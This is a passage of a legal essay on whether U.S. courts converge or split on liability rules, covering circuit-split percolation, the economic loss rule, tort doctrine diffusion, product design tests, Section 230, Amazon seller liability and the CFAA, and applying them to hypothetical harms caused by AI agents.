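Some judges and scholars think the Supreme Court should let splits continue for a while, a process they call percolation. Several courts work on the same question and can expose weaknesses in each other's reasoning, and the Supreme Court eventually chooses with the benefit of all their opinions. Meanwhile, a mistake affects only part of the country. The Court made a similar argument in 1900, when it warned that if appeals courts had to follow one another, an "indiscreet" early decision could gain weight with each repetition until it bound everyone, which is very close to what economists now call a cascade.

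In 1983 Judge J. Clifford Wallace put the trade-off as an equation:

*V* = *Q* − (*D* + *U*)

The value of a circuit split is the improvement it brings to the final rule, minus the harm from waiting for a definitive answer and from uncertainty in the meantime. Justice William Rehnquist doubted that the improvement was large. He argued that many statutes have no obviously correct reading, so people need a definitive answer more than a perfect one. Hellman's *Preserving the Essential Role of the Supreme Court* defends percolation against Rehnquist.

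A tax case illustrates both the benefit and the harm. In 1998 the Sixth Circuit held that the crime of obstructing the tax authorities requires knowledge of a pending investigation. Other circuits disagreed. Federal Tax Crimes reports that the government opposed Supreme Court review, partly because the Sixth Circuit might still correct itself. The Court took the case in 2017 and the next year largely adopted the Sixth Circuit's narrower reading. By then, people elsewhere had faced prosecution under a broader rule for twenty years.

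Shauku tested whether such learning is typical. Percolation needs an eventual decision, and 70 per cent of the splits had none. If the Court were waiting in order to learn, most of the rest should have ended after a few years. But only 6 of the 46 resolved splits ended within Shauku's window of two to six years, while 17 ended sooner and 23 later. The number of courts involved fits the theory better, since 31 of the 46 ended after three to seven circuits had ruled.

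Shauku also found that the circuit that started the split won only 24 times out of 46, so breaking with the others was not a strong sign that it had noticed something they missed. The side with more circuits won 22 times. The circuit with the heaviest caseload in a field did somewhat better, winning about 64 per cent of the time, though it won only a third of the time in securities law. An earlier study by Tiberi, which Shauku cites, found that commentators received Supreme Court decisions that followed percolation no better than those that did not, and that Congress was no less likely to override them.

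The record of which side wins is weaker evidence than it looks that the justices don't learn from the circuits' opinions. The Supreme Court mostly takes questions on which both sides have respectable arguments, so the side that started a disagreement may win about half the time even if the justices learn a great deal from those opinions. Priest and Klein similarly expected close cases to split evenly at trial. Other researchers, whom Shauku also cites, found that the justices tend to favour the side with more circuits. The long list of undecided splits is harder for supporters of percolation to explain.

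Circuits may learn from each other even when the Supreme Court never intervenes. Taboni modelled two courts that rule in turn, each with its own leanings and some private information about the case. The second court should learn more from a ruling that goes against the first court's usual leanings. Consistent with this, greater ideological distance between the courts made a split more likely when the earlier ruling matched the first court's relative bias, and less likely when it ran against that bias. The order in which circuits ruled also mattered in ways that would be hard to explain if they ignored one another.

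Under the law of the circuit, however, this learning helps mainly the circuits that rule late, because the first ones cannot easily use what the others discover. Sassman proposes letting a panel reconsider its circuit's precedent when another circuit has since disagreed. That reform would be especially useful in cases about AI agents, since the first panels will rule with the least evidence about how agents behave. It would also make federal law less stable for companies that relied on the first ruling.

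### Odds for federal questions about AI agents

If the appeals courts eventually decide 100 separate questions about AI agents under federal statutes, about 35 would produce a split at Taboni's rate. The Supreme Court would resolve about 12 of those splits at Beim and Rader's rate of one-third, or 9 at Shauku's rate of 26 per cent. Circuits and Congress would end one or two more.

That leaves 21 to 24 splits that neither the courts nor Congress resolves. In Hellman's sample, 63 of the 139 such conflicts faded anyway. If splits over AI agents faded at the same rate, 12 or 13 would last. If none faded, as Beim and Rader's findings suggest, all of them would last. These figures are rough because I calculated them by multiplying rates from samples drawn in different ways, but they imply that between an eighth and a quarter of federal questions about AI agents would divide the circuits for a long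 time.

The Supreme Court may review these splits more often than usual, since many of the questions will concern statutes that apply across the economy, and companies that run agents nationwide can afford to petition. Settlement makes review less likely, because a developer that has lost in one circuit may prefer to pay the victim rather than risk a national ruling against it.

A split's chance of ending also depends on its age. The Supreme Court has about a one-in-three chance of settling a new split, most likely in the first three years. About 128 of Shauku's splits lasted roughly six years or longer, and only 23 of them had ended by 2015. A company that has waited six years for a uniform rule should probably plan for the split to continue.

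These odds do not apply to state tort law, where the Supreme Court cannot impose a common rule. In Shauku's count, 46 of the 151 splits ended, and the Court ended 39 of them. The other 7 are less than 5 per cent of the total. That figure is not an estimate for the states either, because circuits may make less effort to end a split when they expect the Supreme Court to do it, and a state high court, unlike a three-judge federal panel, can overrule its own precedent.

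## Studies of how state courts' tort rules spread and diverge

Fifty state high courts can agree on a question of tort law only by reaching the same answer separately or by borrowing it from one another. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) followed one rule through 35 years of appeals to test whether they do. They did not find steady improvement, although that result would have suited both Posner, who had started the debate by describing the common law as efficient, and Shleifer, who had helped build the dog-bite model.

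### Leaking windows

The study tracked the economic loss rule, which bars a tort claim when the victim has lost only money. Suppose a builder installs a house's windows carelessly and they let in rain. The owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting the windows, though a contract or warranty may cover it. If the water also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort, because the carelessness damaged something other than what the builder sold. The modern rule dates from *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), in which a truck with defective brakes overturned. California's Supreme Court held that the buyer could recover his repair costs and lost profits only under the warranty.

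AI agents will raise the same problem. If a coding agent writes software that doesn't work, the customer has a defective product, like a leaking window. If the agent deletes the customer's database, the customer may have suffered damage to other property, like furniture ruined by the leak, provided the court regards data as property.

The economic argument for the rule is that a homeowner and a builder can agree in advance who bears which risk, and they know their business better than a judge does. In all but 11 of the disputes in the study, the two sides had a contract or could have made one. Deployers and developers can also make contracts with each other, but the sawmill and the firm that built the furniture maker's model are strangers. The argument for applying the rule between strangers is that it protects firms from unpredictable claims. The results therefore apply most directly to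 disputes among the companies that build, sell and use agents.

Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for construction appeals that mentioned economic loss, and found 461 disputes that state courts had decided between 1970 and 2005. Property owners had brought 71 per cent of them, and builders most of the rest. The researchers recorded which rule the court applied in each dispute and did not rely on who won, because settlement distorts win rates.

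To test for convergence on the efficient rule, they had to define it, and they considered three candidates. On the strict view, courts should apply the economic loss rule without exceptions. On the middle view, they should allow only the exceptions that the vast majority of states recognise. These cover fraud, damage to other property, and a few duties that exist apart from the contract, such as an architect's duty to a general contractor. On the broad view, the right answer depends on facts available to the judge but not to a researcher reading the opinions.

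The strict view predicts that all exceptions will die out. The middle view predicts that only "idiosyncratic" exceptions will, meaning those that some courts accept and others reject on similar facts. Colorado's courts, for example, hold that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while a Utah court held the opposite in a nearly identical case. The broad view fits almost any pattern, so the data could not refute it.

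### Twenty years of agreement, then ten of drift

Courts applied the rule without exception in 63 per cent of the disputes. They made exceptions in the other 171, relying on generally recognised exceptions in 114 and idiosyncratic ones in 57. The share of disputes with an exception fell for about two decades to a low in the early 1990s, then rose. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about a tenth of disputes by the mid-1990s and then also became more common. Niblett and colleagues write that they would have reported convergence if they had done the study ten years earlier.

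That admission should caution anyone who counts AI rulings in the 2040s. The apparent convergence lasted about twenty years, twice the ten years required by the test for convergence set out at the start, and then reversed.

The later exceptions might have been improvements, or responses to facts that the opinions left out. The dissents are some evidence against this. At least one judge dissented in 10 of the 114 decisions that applied a generally recognised exception (8.8 per cent), and in 11 of the 57 that applied an idiosyncratic one (19.3 per cent). If special facts had justified the idiosyncratic exceptions, other judges who heard the same facts should have dissented less often. But 11 decisions with a dissent is a small number, and a good new rule can provoke dissent at first.

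The extent of disagreement depends on whether one counts results or rules. Courts applied the economic loss rule or a generally recognised exception in 88 per cent of disputes. In 61 of those disputes, the court accepted an idiosyncratic exception in principle but found that the facts did not fit it. Together with the remaining 57 disputes, that makes 118, or 26 per cent, in which the court endorsed a rule that other states reject. Agreement was therefore 88 per cent on results but 74 per cent on rules. The four-fifths threshold for convergence lies between these figures, but it is a share of states, whereas they are shares of disputes.

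### What explains the drift

From the mid-1980s, a shrinking share of plaintiffs alleged negligence, which the rule usually bars, and a growing share alleged fraud or negligent misrepresentation. This shift explains part of the rise in generally recognised exceptions, but not the idiosyncratic ones, because plaintiffs were not winning with new theories. Courts were adopting exceptions that courts in other states had already considered and rejected. A strong tendency to copy the majority would have prevented this.

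Victims of AI agents will probably change their claims in the same way. If a state's courts reject negligence claims for lost revenue, the next plaintiff will allege that the developer misled customers about the agent's safety. The negligence rule will look settled, but courts will still be deciding whether developers are liable for lost revenue.

Courts applied idiosyncratic exceptions in 14.6 per cent of disputes without an express written contract and in 8.7 per cent of disputes with one. Posner's argument for the rule supports the opposite pattern, because it holds that courts should not rescue parties who could have written a contract but didn't. After 1997 the exceptions became more common even where the parties had a written contract.

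The parties' economic power mattered at least as much. The study classed individual owners, residents' associations and small builders as weak, and manufacturers, developers and commercial owners as strong. Weak plaintiffs suing strong defendants received an idiosyncratic exception in 17.6 per cent of disputes, compared with 7.4 per cent when both sides were strong. This difference looks like sympathy for weak plaintiffs, who still did better when Niblett and colleagues controlled for state and year. Strong plaintiffs suing weak defendants also received an exception in 17.6 per cent of disputes, which sympathy would not explain, but there were only 34 such disputes, so the figure may be due to chance. If sympathy does influence judges, suits by individuals against large AI developers should produce more exceptions than usual.

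The US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River*, a 1986 shipping case that did not bind state courts on state law. State decisions that cited the case denied recovery 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for later decisions that did not cite it. But exceptions to the rule had already been declining for at least a decade, and the ruling did not speed up the decline. The share of decisions citing *East River* fell after the early 1990s. Some judges may have cited it only to support a result they had already chosen.

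State courts also depart from the Supreme Court where state law lets them. *State-Court Departures from the Supreme Court* (Green, Langley and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,013 Supreme Court cases, about one in thirty, that a legal research service marks as "Not Followed on State Law Grounds". A Supreme Court opinion on AI agents under a federal statute would probably influence state tort law for a time without settling it.

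New York's courts made exceptions in 16 per cent of disputes and California's in 53 per cent. California's rate fell over time while Florida's rose. Neither region, economic growth, the way states choose judges nor the judges' political ideology explained the variation between states.

States with more cases did use idiosyncratic exceptions less often, and in states with more than ten decisions, the first ten contained more of these exceptions than the later ones did. But about three-quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1997 came from states with at least ten cases, so experience slowed the drift but did not stop it. The 461 disputes average about nine per state over 35 years. If developers settle most claims and send others to arbitration, many states will have fewer appeals than that to learn from about AI agents.

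### One industry, one disputed rule

The study covers a single industry, and scholars dispute where contract should end and tort begin. Niblett and colleagues accept that courts would agree faster on less controversial doctrines. Their search also missed early cases in which the judge did not use the term "economic loss", and plaintiffs probably recovered more often in those cases. Including them would have raised the early rate of exceptions and made the decline steeper, but it would not have removed the rise after the mid-1990s.

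Other features of the test favoured convergence, but the courts still diverged. Construction changed little between 1970 and 2005 and works in much the same way in every state, so Niblett and colleagues could reasonably assume that one rule was best everywhere throughout the period. The courts also had a single, familiar rule to apply.

AI agents change every year, which will give courts both good reasons and pretexts for distinguishing one another's cases. Some of the resulting differences might be sensible responses to new technology. A researcher reading the opinions later would have trouble telling these from mere disagreement, because they could no longer assume that a single rule is best.

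### How fast doctrines travel

Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, traced the spread of 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They found that court-made rules spread very differently from statutes, mainly because a court has to wait for someone to bring a suitable case, while a legislature can copy a neighbouring state's law in its next session.

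Canon and Baum wrote that tort doctrines had historically spread slowly because of judicial restraint and a shortage of cases. They found that courts in more populous states innovated more, and thought that growing litigation was shortening the delay. Wyoming's high court may therefore not get to rule on AI agents until long after California's does.

A doctrine can spread quickly once suitable cases arrive. *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Bird and Smythe, 2008) examines three exceptions to the rule that an American employer may dismiss a worker for any reason. One holds employers to the promises in their staff handbooks. Michigan's high court adopted it in a highly publicised case in 1980, California followed a year later, and courts in 25 other states had done so by 1986. Another exception protects workers whose dismissal violates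 public policy, such as those fired for missing work for jury duty. A California court adopted it in 1959, but it did not spread widely until the 1980s, with 34 states adopting it between 1979 and 1994.

The handbook exception was adopted by 41 states and the public policy exception by 43, more than four-fifths in each case. Only 11 adopted the third exception, which covers employers who dismiss workers to avoid paying what they owe, such as a pension about to vest. Even if all of the other 39 states had considered and rejected it, they would make up 78 per cent, just short of the four-fifths threshold. The three exceptions are related and arose in the same field and period, but states accepted them at very different rates.

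Few state high court decisions, however, are followed in other states. *"Followed Rates" and Leading State Cases* (Dear and Jessen, 2007) counts the decisions that a legal citation service's editors marked as "followed", meaning that a later court relied on them as controlling or persuasive. This is better than counting all citations, since a judge may cite a case only to disagree with it. Between 1940 and 2005, courts in other states followed about 24,400 state high court decisions at least once, and most of them only once. The median state had 453 such decisions, or about seven a year, although many high courts write around a hundred opinions a year.

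California led with 1,260 followed decisions, ahead of Washington with 942 and Colorado with 848. Dear and Jessen both worked for California's Supreme Court, but earlier studies had also ranked it first. Dear and Jessen suggest that a large and varied population brings California important cases, that the court chooses carefully among them, and that its long, well-researched opinions are easier for other judges to rely on. The most-followed decision they found, *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), let close relatives recover for the distress of witnessing an accident. Courts elsewhere followed it 20 times, and *Seely* only 10 times in forty years.

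These numbers understate influence, because a ruling may change business practice across the country so thoroughly that the question never comes up again. Still, other courts do not seem to have rushed to copy California. Of the later decisions that followed the 14 most-followed California decisions from the three decades after 1940, barely a tenth came within ten years and more than three-fifths came after at least 25 years. For the leading decisions of 1970 to 1989, the share within ten years was nearly 30 per cent. Courts published fewer opinions in the earlier period, which explains some of the delay. Dear and Jessen also think that a judge about to extend the law may look for an old case to make the step seem well grounded, in which case the precedent did not cause the decision.

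So if a California court issues the first ruling on AI agents, other courts will probably read it, but most may not rely on it for years. That delay would leave more time to correct a mistake than under the cascade model, but it would also make uniformity less likely in the first decade, when companies most want it.

### Which courts influence which

*The Transmission of Legal Precedent among State Supreme Courts* (Hinkle and Nelson, 2016) found that state high courts cite nearby and prestigious courts in other states more than others. It covered every citation in every decision that the 52 state high courts made in 2010 (Texas and Oklahoma have two each). Dear and Jessen had doubted that distance still mattered once judges could search cases by computer. *The Transmission of Legal Precedent Across the Australian State Supreme Courts* found the same effect of distance among Australian courts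 over the twentieth century.

The evidence is less clear on whether neighbouring states also adopt the same rules. Canon and Baum found that the order in which states adopted tort doctrines did not match recognisable regions or regional political cultures. Harris (1985), in *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts*, disagreed after analysing more than 18,000 citations between states from 1870 to 1970. Lutz (1997), in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States*, also found clear regional leaders in the spread of eight tort doctrines, though some of these leaders had not been early adopters.

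The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Judges can cite courts in neighboring states out of habit while deciding for other reasons, so regional citation is weak evidence that the law itself is regional. Lutz's result is harder to dismiss because it concerns the adoption of rules.

Bird and Smythe found that earlier adoptions of the employment exceptions in states within the same federal circuit generally influenced a state's courts more than adoptions in states that shared a border, a census region or a series of published law reports. Their later study of strict product liability, *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012), found the same pattern. The circuit's influence is odd because federal appeals courts have no authority over state employment law. One possible explanation is that judges and lawyers meet more often within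 a circuit. A precedent can also have an effect before a case reaches a judge, by encouraging a dismissed worker to sue or a lawyer to take the case. Economic variables did not significantly affect adoption of the employment exceptions, though judges had reason to worry about jobs.

If this holds for AI agents, states could form blocs based more on professional networks than on the size of their technology industries. Law firms that bring similar suits in many states may weaken these blocs by making the same arguments in each.

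Why courts cite each other matters for lock-in, because a court that weighs a precedent before following it can also reject it. Matthews (2024), in *Learning from and Emulating Their Peers*, tried to separate learning from imitation in citations between state high courts from 1960 to 2010. Matthews treated it as a sign of imitation if much-cited courts attracted still more citations. In family law, already being cited made a court less likely to be cited again, and in cases on judges' misconduct the effect was not significant. These results are evidence against a simple cascade of imitation.

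The positive evidence for learning is weaker and comes only from the misconduct cases, where a court that cited a second court also tended to cite a third court that the second had cited. Matthews interprets this as learning, but judges who copied the second court's citations without reading the cases would produce the same pattern. The study found neither learning nor imitation in family law, and it did not cover tort.

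*Evolution of Common Law Systems* maps the citations among 760,000 federal opinions published from 1790 to 2024. Hundreds of small clusters of cases that cited one another appeared each decade, and more than 90 per cent disappeared within twenty years, while every major field kept a single line of citations for at least a century. If AI law follows a similar pattern, most early experiments will not last. But the clusters show which cases judges cite together, and courts in a field can keep citing the same founding cases while disagreeing about what they require. For example, courts still disagreed over the economic loss rule after *Seely*.

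### Rules that nearly every state shares

Despite the drift in construction law, states share many basic tort rules. According to Marquette Lawyer (2022), state after state adopted strict product liability between 1920 and 1970 and ended old immunities from suit, such as those of charities. States also began to replace contributory negligence, which denied any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault, with comparative negligence, which reduces the award instead. In *The new ideology of tort law*, Schuck observed that liability later grew "in almost all jurisdictions" for doctors, landlords and manufacturers alike.

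This record shows that state tort law can converge. It is weaker evidence that litigation produces convergence, because legislatures made much of the change to comparative negligence. It also shows more clearly that states moved in the same direction than that they adopted the same rule. Four states, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, still generally bar a victim who was partly at fault from recovering damages. The others disagree about whether a victim who was mostly at fault can recover anything.

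Similarly, state courts widely accept the general principle of the economic loss rule but disagree about its exceptions. Niblett and colleagues examined how courts applied the rule and found that they did not converge. A study that only counted the states that had the rule would have found convergence. Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on the dispute.

Most courts will probably agree that a company must take reasonable care when it gives an AI agent access to other people's systems, because existing negligence law already supports that rule. They are much more likely to disagree about the questions on which the sawmill's $1 million depends: whether deleted records are property, whether a developer owes any duty to strangers, and whether asking a person to confirm each deletion is careful enough.

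In wrongful-discharge law, such disagreement has survived under a shared rule. After most states began to enforce promises in staff handbooks, many employers added disclaimers, and some courts have held these ineffective. An employer's disclaimer can therefore work in one state and fail in another, even though both recognise the handbook exception. AI companies will also write disclaimers, and courts may disagree about those in the same way.

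Long-standing agreement can also end. Every state had accepted the employer's right to dismiss workers at will by the early twentieth century, and by the middle of the century few people challenged it in court. Within another fifty years most states had limited it.

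## How courts handled liability for earlier technologies

Since the 1960s, American courts have repeatedly had to decide who pays for harm done by new kinds of products and services, and they have agreed on some questions but not others. State courts agreed within about a decade that makers of defective products must, even without proof of carelessness, compensate the people they injure, but then disagreed about what makes a design defective. Federal courts followed one early opinion on internet platforms for a generation, but split over a computer crime law for twenty years until the Supreme Court resolved the disagreement. State courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is the seller of goods that other firms list on its website.

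### Strict liability for defective products

Before the 1960s, a person hurt by a badly made product had two main ways to seek compensation, both difficult. A negligence claim required proof of what had gone wrong in the factory. A warranty claim, based on a seller's express or implied promise about the goods, was usually available only to the buyer and could fail if the buyer complained late or the seller had disclaimed the promise. Courts had to decide whether victims could recover from the manufacturer without proving carelessness or having a contract with it.

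In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. He was later using it as a lathe when a block of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which appealed, arguing that he had waited more than ten months to give notice of his warranty claim.

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, excused the plaintiff's late notice. The court could have stopped there, but it also held the manufacturer strictly liable in tort. The rule covered any manufacturer that puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, if a defect then injures someone. Its purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries instead of victims "powerless to protect themselves".

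Neither side had asked for this rule. Both argued mainly about notice, as did the only outside brief, which came from a plastics company facing a similar case. Other manufacturers and insurers, the frequent litigants with the most to lose, filed nothing.

The rule then spread through section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved in 1964. A Restatement summarizes case law, and courts can choose whether to adopt it. Section 402A makes commercial sellers liable for physical harm from unreasonably dangerous defective products, even if they took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

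Fourteen states adopted strict products liability within three years, and the number had tripled to about 42 (84 per cent) after about a decade, according to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025). *Order out of Chaos* (Vetri, 2009) argues that no other common-law principle has spread so widely and quickly in the United States. The reference chapter *Products Liability* lists five states that still do not recognise such claims: Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia. Alabama's high court chose a halfway rule in 1976, under which victims need not allege negligence but the idea of fault survives. Even without Alabama, 44 states (88 per cent) agree, which is above the four-fifths threshold for convergence.

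The evidence behind section 402A was much weaker than it looked. William Prosser, who led its drafting, cited forty cases to show a trend toward strict liability. George Priest checked them two decades later and found that only three clearly supported the trend and five possibly did. In the other 32, courts had merely relaxed the contract requirement and let victims recover in warranty or negligence.

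Priest thought the text met little resistance because its drafters meant to change little. Of the 54 examples in the official comments, 51 involved manufacturing defects, in which a product, such as contaminated food, departs from its maker's own specifications. Victims in such cases were usually winning already on one legal ground or another. In *Prosser's The Fall of the Citadel*, Abraham (2016) says Prosser mainly wanted to abolish the contract requirement and had not designed a full replacement for the old law.

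In a 1963 case about a passenger's death in an airliner, three of the seven judges on New York's highest court objected to strict liability, calling it "a theory of social planning that is still much in dispute". They thought only a legislature, after hearings, could judge how well an industry would spread the cost of accidents.

Politics had some influence on which states adopted the rule. *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* found that state courts were more likely to adopt it when one party, whichever it was, controlled both the legislature and the executive. This may be because a united government can more easily undo an unpopular ruling, so a court risks less by making one.

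### What makes a design defective

A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the item with others from the same production line. A dangerous design affects every item, so the court needs another standard. Section 402A did not explicitly provide one, but its comments described a product as unreasonably dangerous if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Priest, the drafters meant this language to protect sellers of products with well-known dangers, but courts turned it into a test for holding manufacturers liable, now called the consumer expectations test.

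The main alternative to the consumer expectations test is the risk-utility test, which compares a design's risks with the cost of making it safer. Suppose every copy of an AI ordering agent can delete a supplier's records without asking anyone. A confirmation step would cost the agent's customers $800,000 a year in delays and prevent $500,000 of losses. The design passes the risk-utility test because the step would cost more than it saves. A jury applying the consumer expectations test could still find the design defective, since most people do not expect an ordering tool to delete anything. Both results could reverse if the danger were well known and the confirmation step cost only $100,000.

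The risk-utility and consumer-expectations tests led to opposite results in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995), in which a driver swerved to avoid a deer and her Ford Bronco II rolled over. The jury found that the vehicle was not defective under the risk-utility test but that Ford had breached an implied warranty, a question that depended on consumers' expectations. New York's highest court held that the two findings were consistent.

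Design cases reached juries in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, and many courts moved toward a risk-utility test. In 1998 the American Law Institute tried to settle which test applied with a third Restatement. It dropped consumer expectations as a separate test and required plaintiffs to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design.

This text did not unite the states as section 402A had, and they have been divided on the rule itself for decades. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half have now abolished or restricted the consumer expectations test, while the others let plaintiffs use it freely, sometimes alongside risk-utility. Vetri cites a 1996 survey that found fourteen different tests, with ten states using more than one. Some legislatures have settled the question by statute. Arkansas, for example,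 has written consumer expectations into its statute, according to a state-by-state survey by Bexis (2010).

Some scholars think the disagreement over tests for design defects is mostly verbal. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, report that in the vast majority of states a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of a safer alternative. They had drafted the third Restatement, so they were assessing their own work, but Vetri also finds that courts mostly require the same proof whatever test they announce. European courts have moved the same way. The EU's 1985 product liability directive refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges have interpreted this as what a reasonable person would expect, which allows evidence about risks and costs.

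Vetri makes exceptions, however, for at least eight existing or emerging types of design case. In these, a plaintiff can rely on other evidence instead of proving a safer design, such as a malfunction in normal use or misleading advertising. The exceptions matter most to people with modest losses, because proving a safer design requires expert witnesses and extensive disclosure of documents, which usually only catastrophic injuries justify. Clune argues that requiring this proof lets judges end cases that juries should decide. A company with $30,000 of deleted data might therefore have a claim worth bringing in one state but not in another.

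The divide may have lasted partly because neither test works well enough to discredit the other. Masterman and Viscusi conclude that courts cannot apply the consumer expectations test predictably and struggle to apply the risk-utility test's factors consistently. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a national survey of appellate decisions, found that judges generally describe the risk-utility test as weighing a product's total risks against its total benefits, when they mean comparing the costs and benefits of one design feature. The difference would be large for AI agents, since a useful agent could easily pass the first comparison even if it lacked a cheap confirmation step.

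### Platform immunity after *Zeran*

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. In defamation law, publishers such as newspapers are liable for what they print, while distributors such as bookshops are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the material is defamatory. Courts had to decide whether Section 230 also protected a service from liability as a distributor if it ignored a complaint.

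In April 1995 an unidentified user of America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a flood of abusive calls. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to publish retractions and failing to screen for more. The Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL in November 1997. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that Congress had protected services from distributor liability as well as publisher liability, because a service that faced liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about.

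Critics objected at once. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court found a sweeping free-speech purpose in a law that Congress wrote to encourage services to screen content. Most appeals courts still adopted the broad reading, including the Tenth Circuit in 2000, the Third and Ninth in 2003, the First in 2007, the Fifth in 2008, the Eighth in 2010, and the Sixth and D.C. Circuits in 2014. The Seventh Circuit expressed doubts but did not create a clear split.

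State courts followed the Fourth Circuit's reading of Section 230, although they were not bound by it. In *Doe v. AOL* (2001), Florida's Supreme Court adopted *Zeran* by four votes to three, in a case about a man who had used AOL chat rooms to market obscene images of a child. A California appeals court later held that distributor liability had survived Section 230. California's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2006, although it found the consequences of such broad immunity disturbing.

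These rulings resemble a cascade, but the courts that followed *Zeran* may also have found it convincing. Congress left that interpretation of Section 230 in place for decades, and a House committee endorsed it in 2002. The California opinion is stronger evidence of lock-in, because the judges criticised the result while adopting it. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned *Zeran* in a 2020 statement when the Supreme Court declined to hear another case. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Court considered whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations but decided the case on other grounds.

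In August 2024, almost 27 years after *Zeran*, the Third Circuit created a split among the federal appeals courts. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said a few weeks earlier that a platform engages in expressive activity when it selects and arranges other people's posts. One judge also criticized *Zeran* directly.

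Other circuits had already shielded platforms from liability for their recommendations. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit did the same in *M.P. v. Meta*, a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the killer. The court treated *Zeran* as binding, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

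The majority in *Anderson* distinguished *Zeran*, as judges do in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model. AOL in 1995 displayed messages that users posted, whereas TikTok chose videos for each viewer. Platforms had chosen content this way for more than a decade before any federal appeals court treated it as a reason to deny them immunity.

### Whether Amazon is a seller

Section 402A applies to anyone in the business of selling a product, including shops, on the theory that a shop can recover its loss from its own supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues* shows that states already differed on the liability of sellers before the Amazon cases, because some had passed laws to protect sellers who had not caused the defect.

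Most goods on Amazon's website come from independent firms, which set the price and own the stock until a customer buys it. Amazon takes payment and a fee, and often stores and delivers the goods. Before May 2019, several courts had accepted Amazon's argument that it provides a service to sellers and is not a seller itself. That month the Fourth Circuit agreed, applying Maryland law, in a case about a house fire that an insurer blamed on a headlamp sold through the site.

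The first prominent appeals ruling against Amazon came in July 2019, in *Oberdorf v. Amazon*. Heather Oberdorf had bought a dog collar on Amazon from a firm called The Furry Gang. The collar's ring broke, and the retractable leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the firm. A divided Third Circuit panel predicted that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court would treat Amazon as the seller. The full Third Circuit vacated that ruling a few weeks later, and in June 2020 it asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to decide the question. The state court agreed, but the parties settled that September, after about four years of litigation, without a binding federal ruling or an answer from the state court.

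In August 2020 a California appeals court ruled against Amazon in *Bolger v. Amazon*, where a replacement laptop battery had exploded and badly burned the buyer. The court stressed how much of the transaction Amazon had controlled. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken the buyer's money and shipped the battery in an Amazon package. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In 2021 another California appeals court extended the liability to a hoverboard that an independent seller had shipped itself.

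The Ohio Supreme Court ruled for Amazon in October 2020, in a case about a teenager who died after taking caffeine powder. The Texas Supreme Court did the same in June 2021, in *Amazon.com v. McMillan*, a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control. Answering a question certified by the Fifth Circuit, it held that a company that never holds title to a product, and so never gives title up, is not its seller. In June 2024 the Louisiana Supreme Court reached the opposite result for goods in Amazon's custody, in a case about a man who died after a fire that his family blamed on a battery charger. Three high courts are far short of the ten needed to call the issue either converged or fragmented, so it remains unsettled.

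Texas and Louisiana disagreed about whether liability should depend on ownership or control of a product. An ownership test gives companies a clear rule to plan around, while a control test places liability on the party best able to remove a dangerous product. A control test would reach more AI developers, because a developer may run the agent on its own servers even when another firm sells it.

Amazon also reduced the number of future disputes that reach court. From September 2021 it offered to pay valid injury and property claims under $1,000 against independent sellers, so customers with small losses get their money sooner.

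### Unauthorised access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets victims sue. Congress defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed about whether this covered employees who were allowed to open a file but used it for a forbidden purpose.

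In the first appeals ruling on the question, *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001), former employees of a travel company had used confidential knowledge to build an automated program that copied prices from the company's website. The First Circuit held that they had probably exceeded their access by breaking a confidentiality agreement. The Seventh Circuit took a similarly broad view in 2006, in an opinion by Richard Posner about a disloyal employee who had erased a work laptop. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits followed in 2010.

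The Ninth Circuit rejected this broad reading in 2012, after a narrower panel ruling in 2009. It warned that the reading could make an employee a federal criminal for playing games on a work computer. The Fourth Circuit agreed the same year, the Second in 2015 and the Sixth in 2020, which left four circuits on each side.

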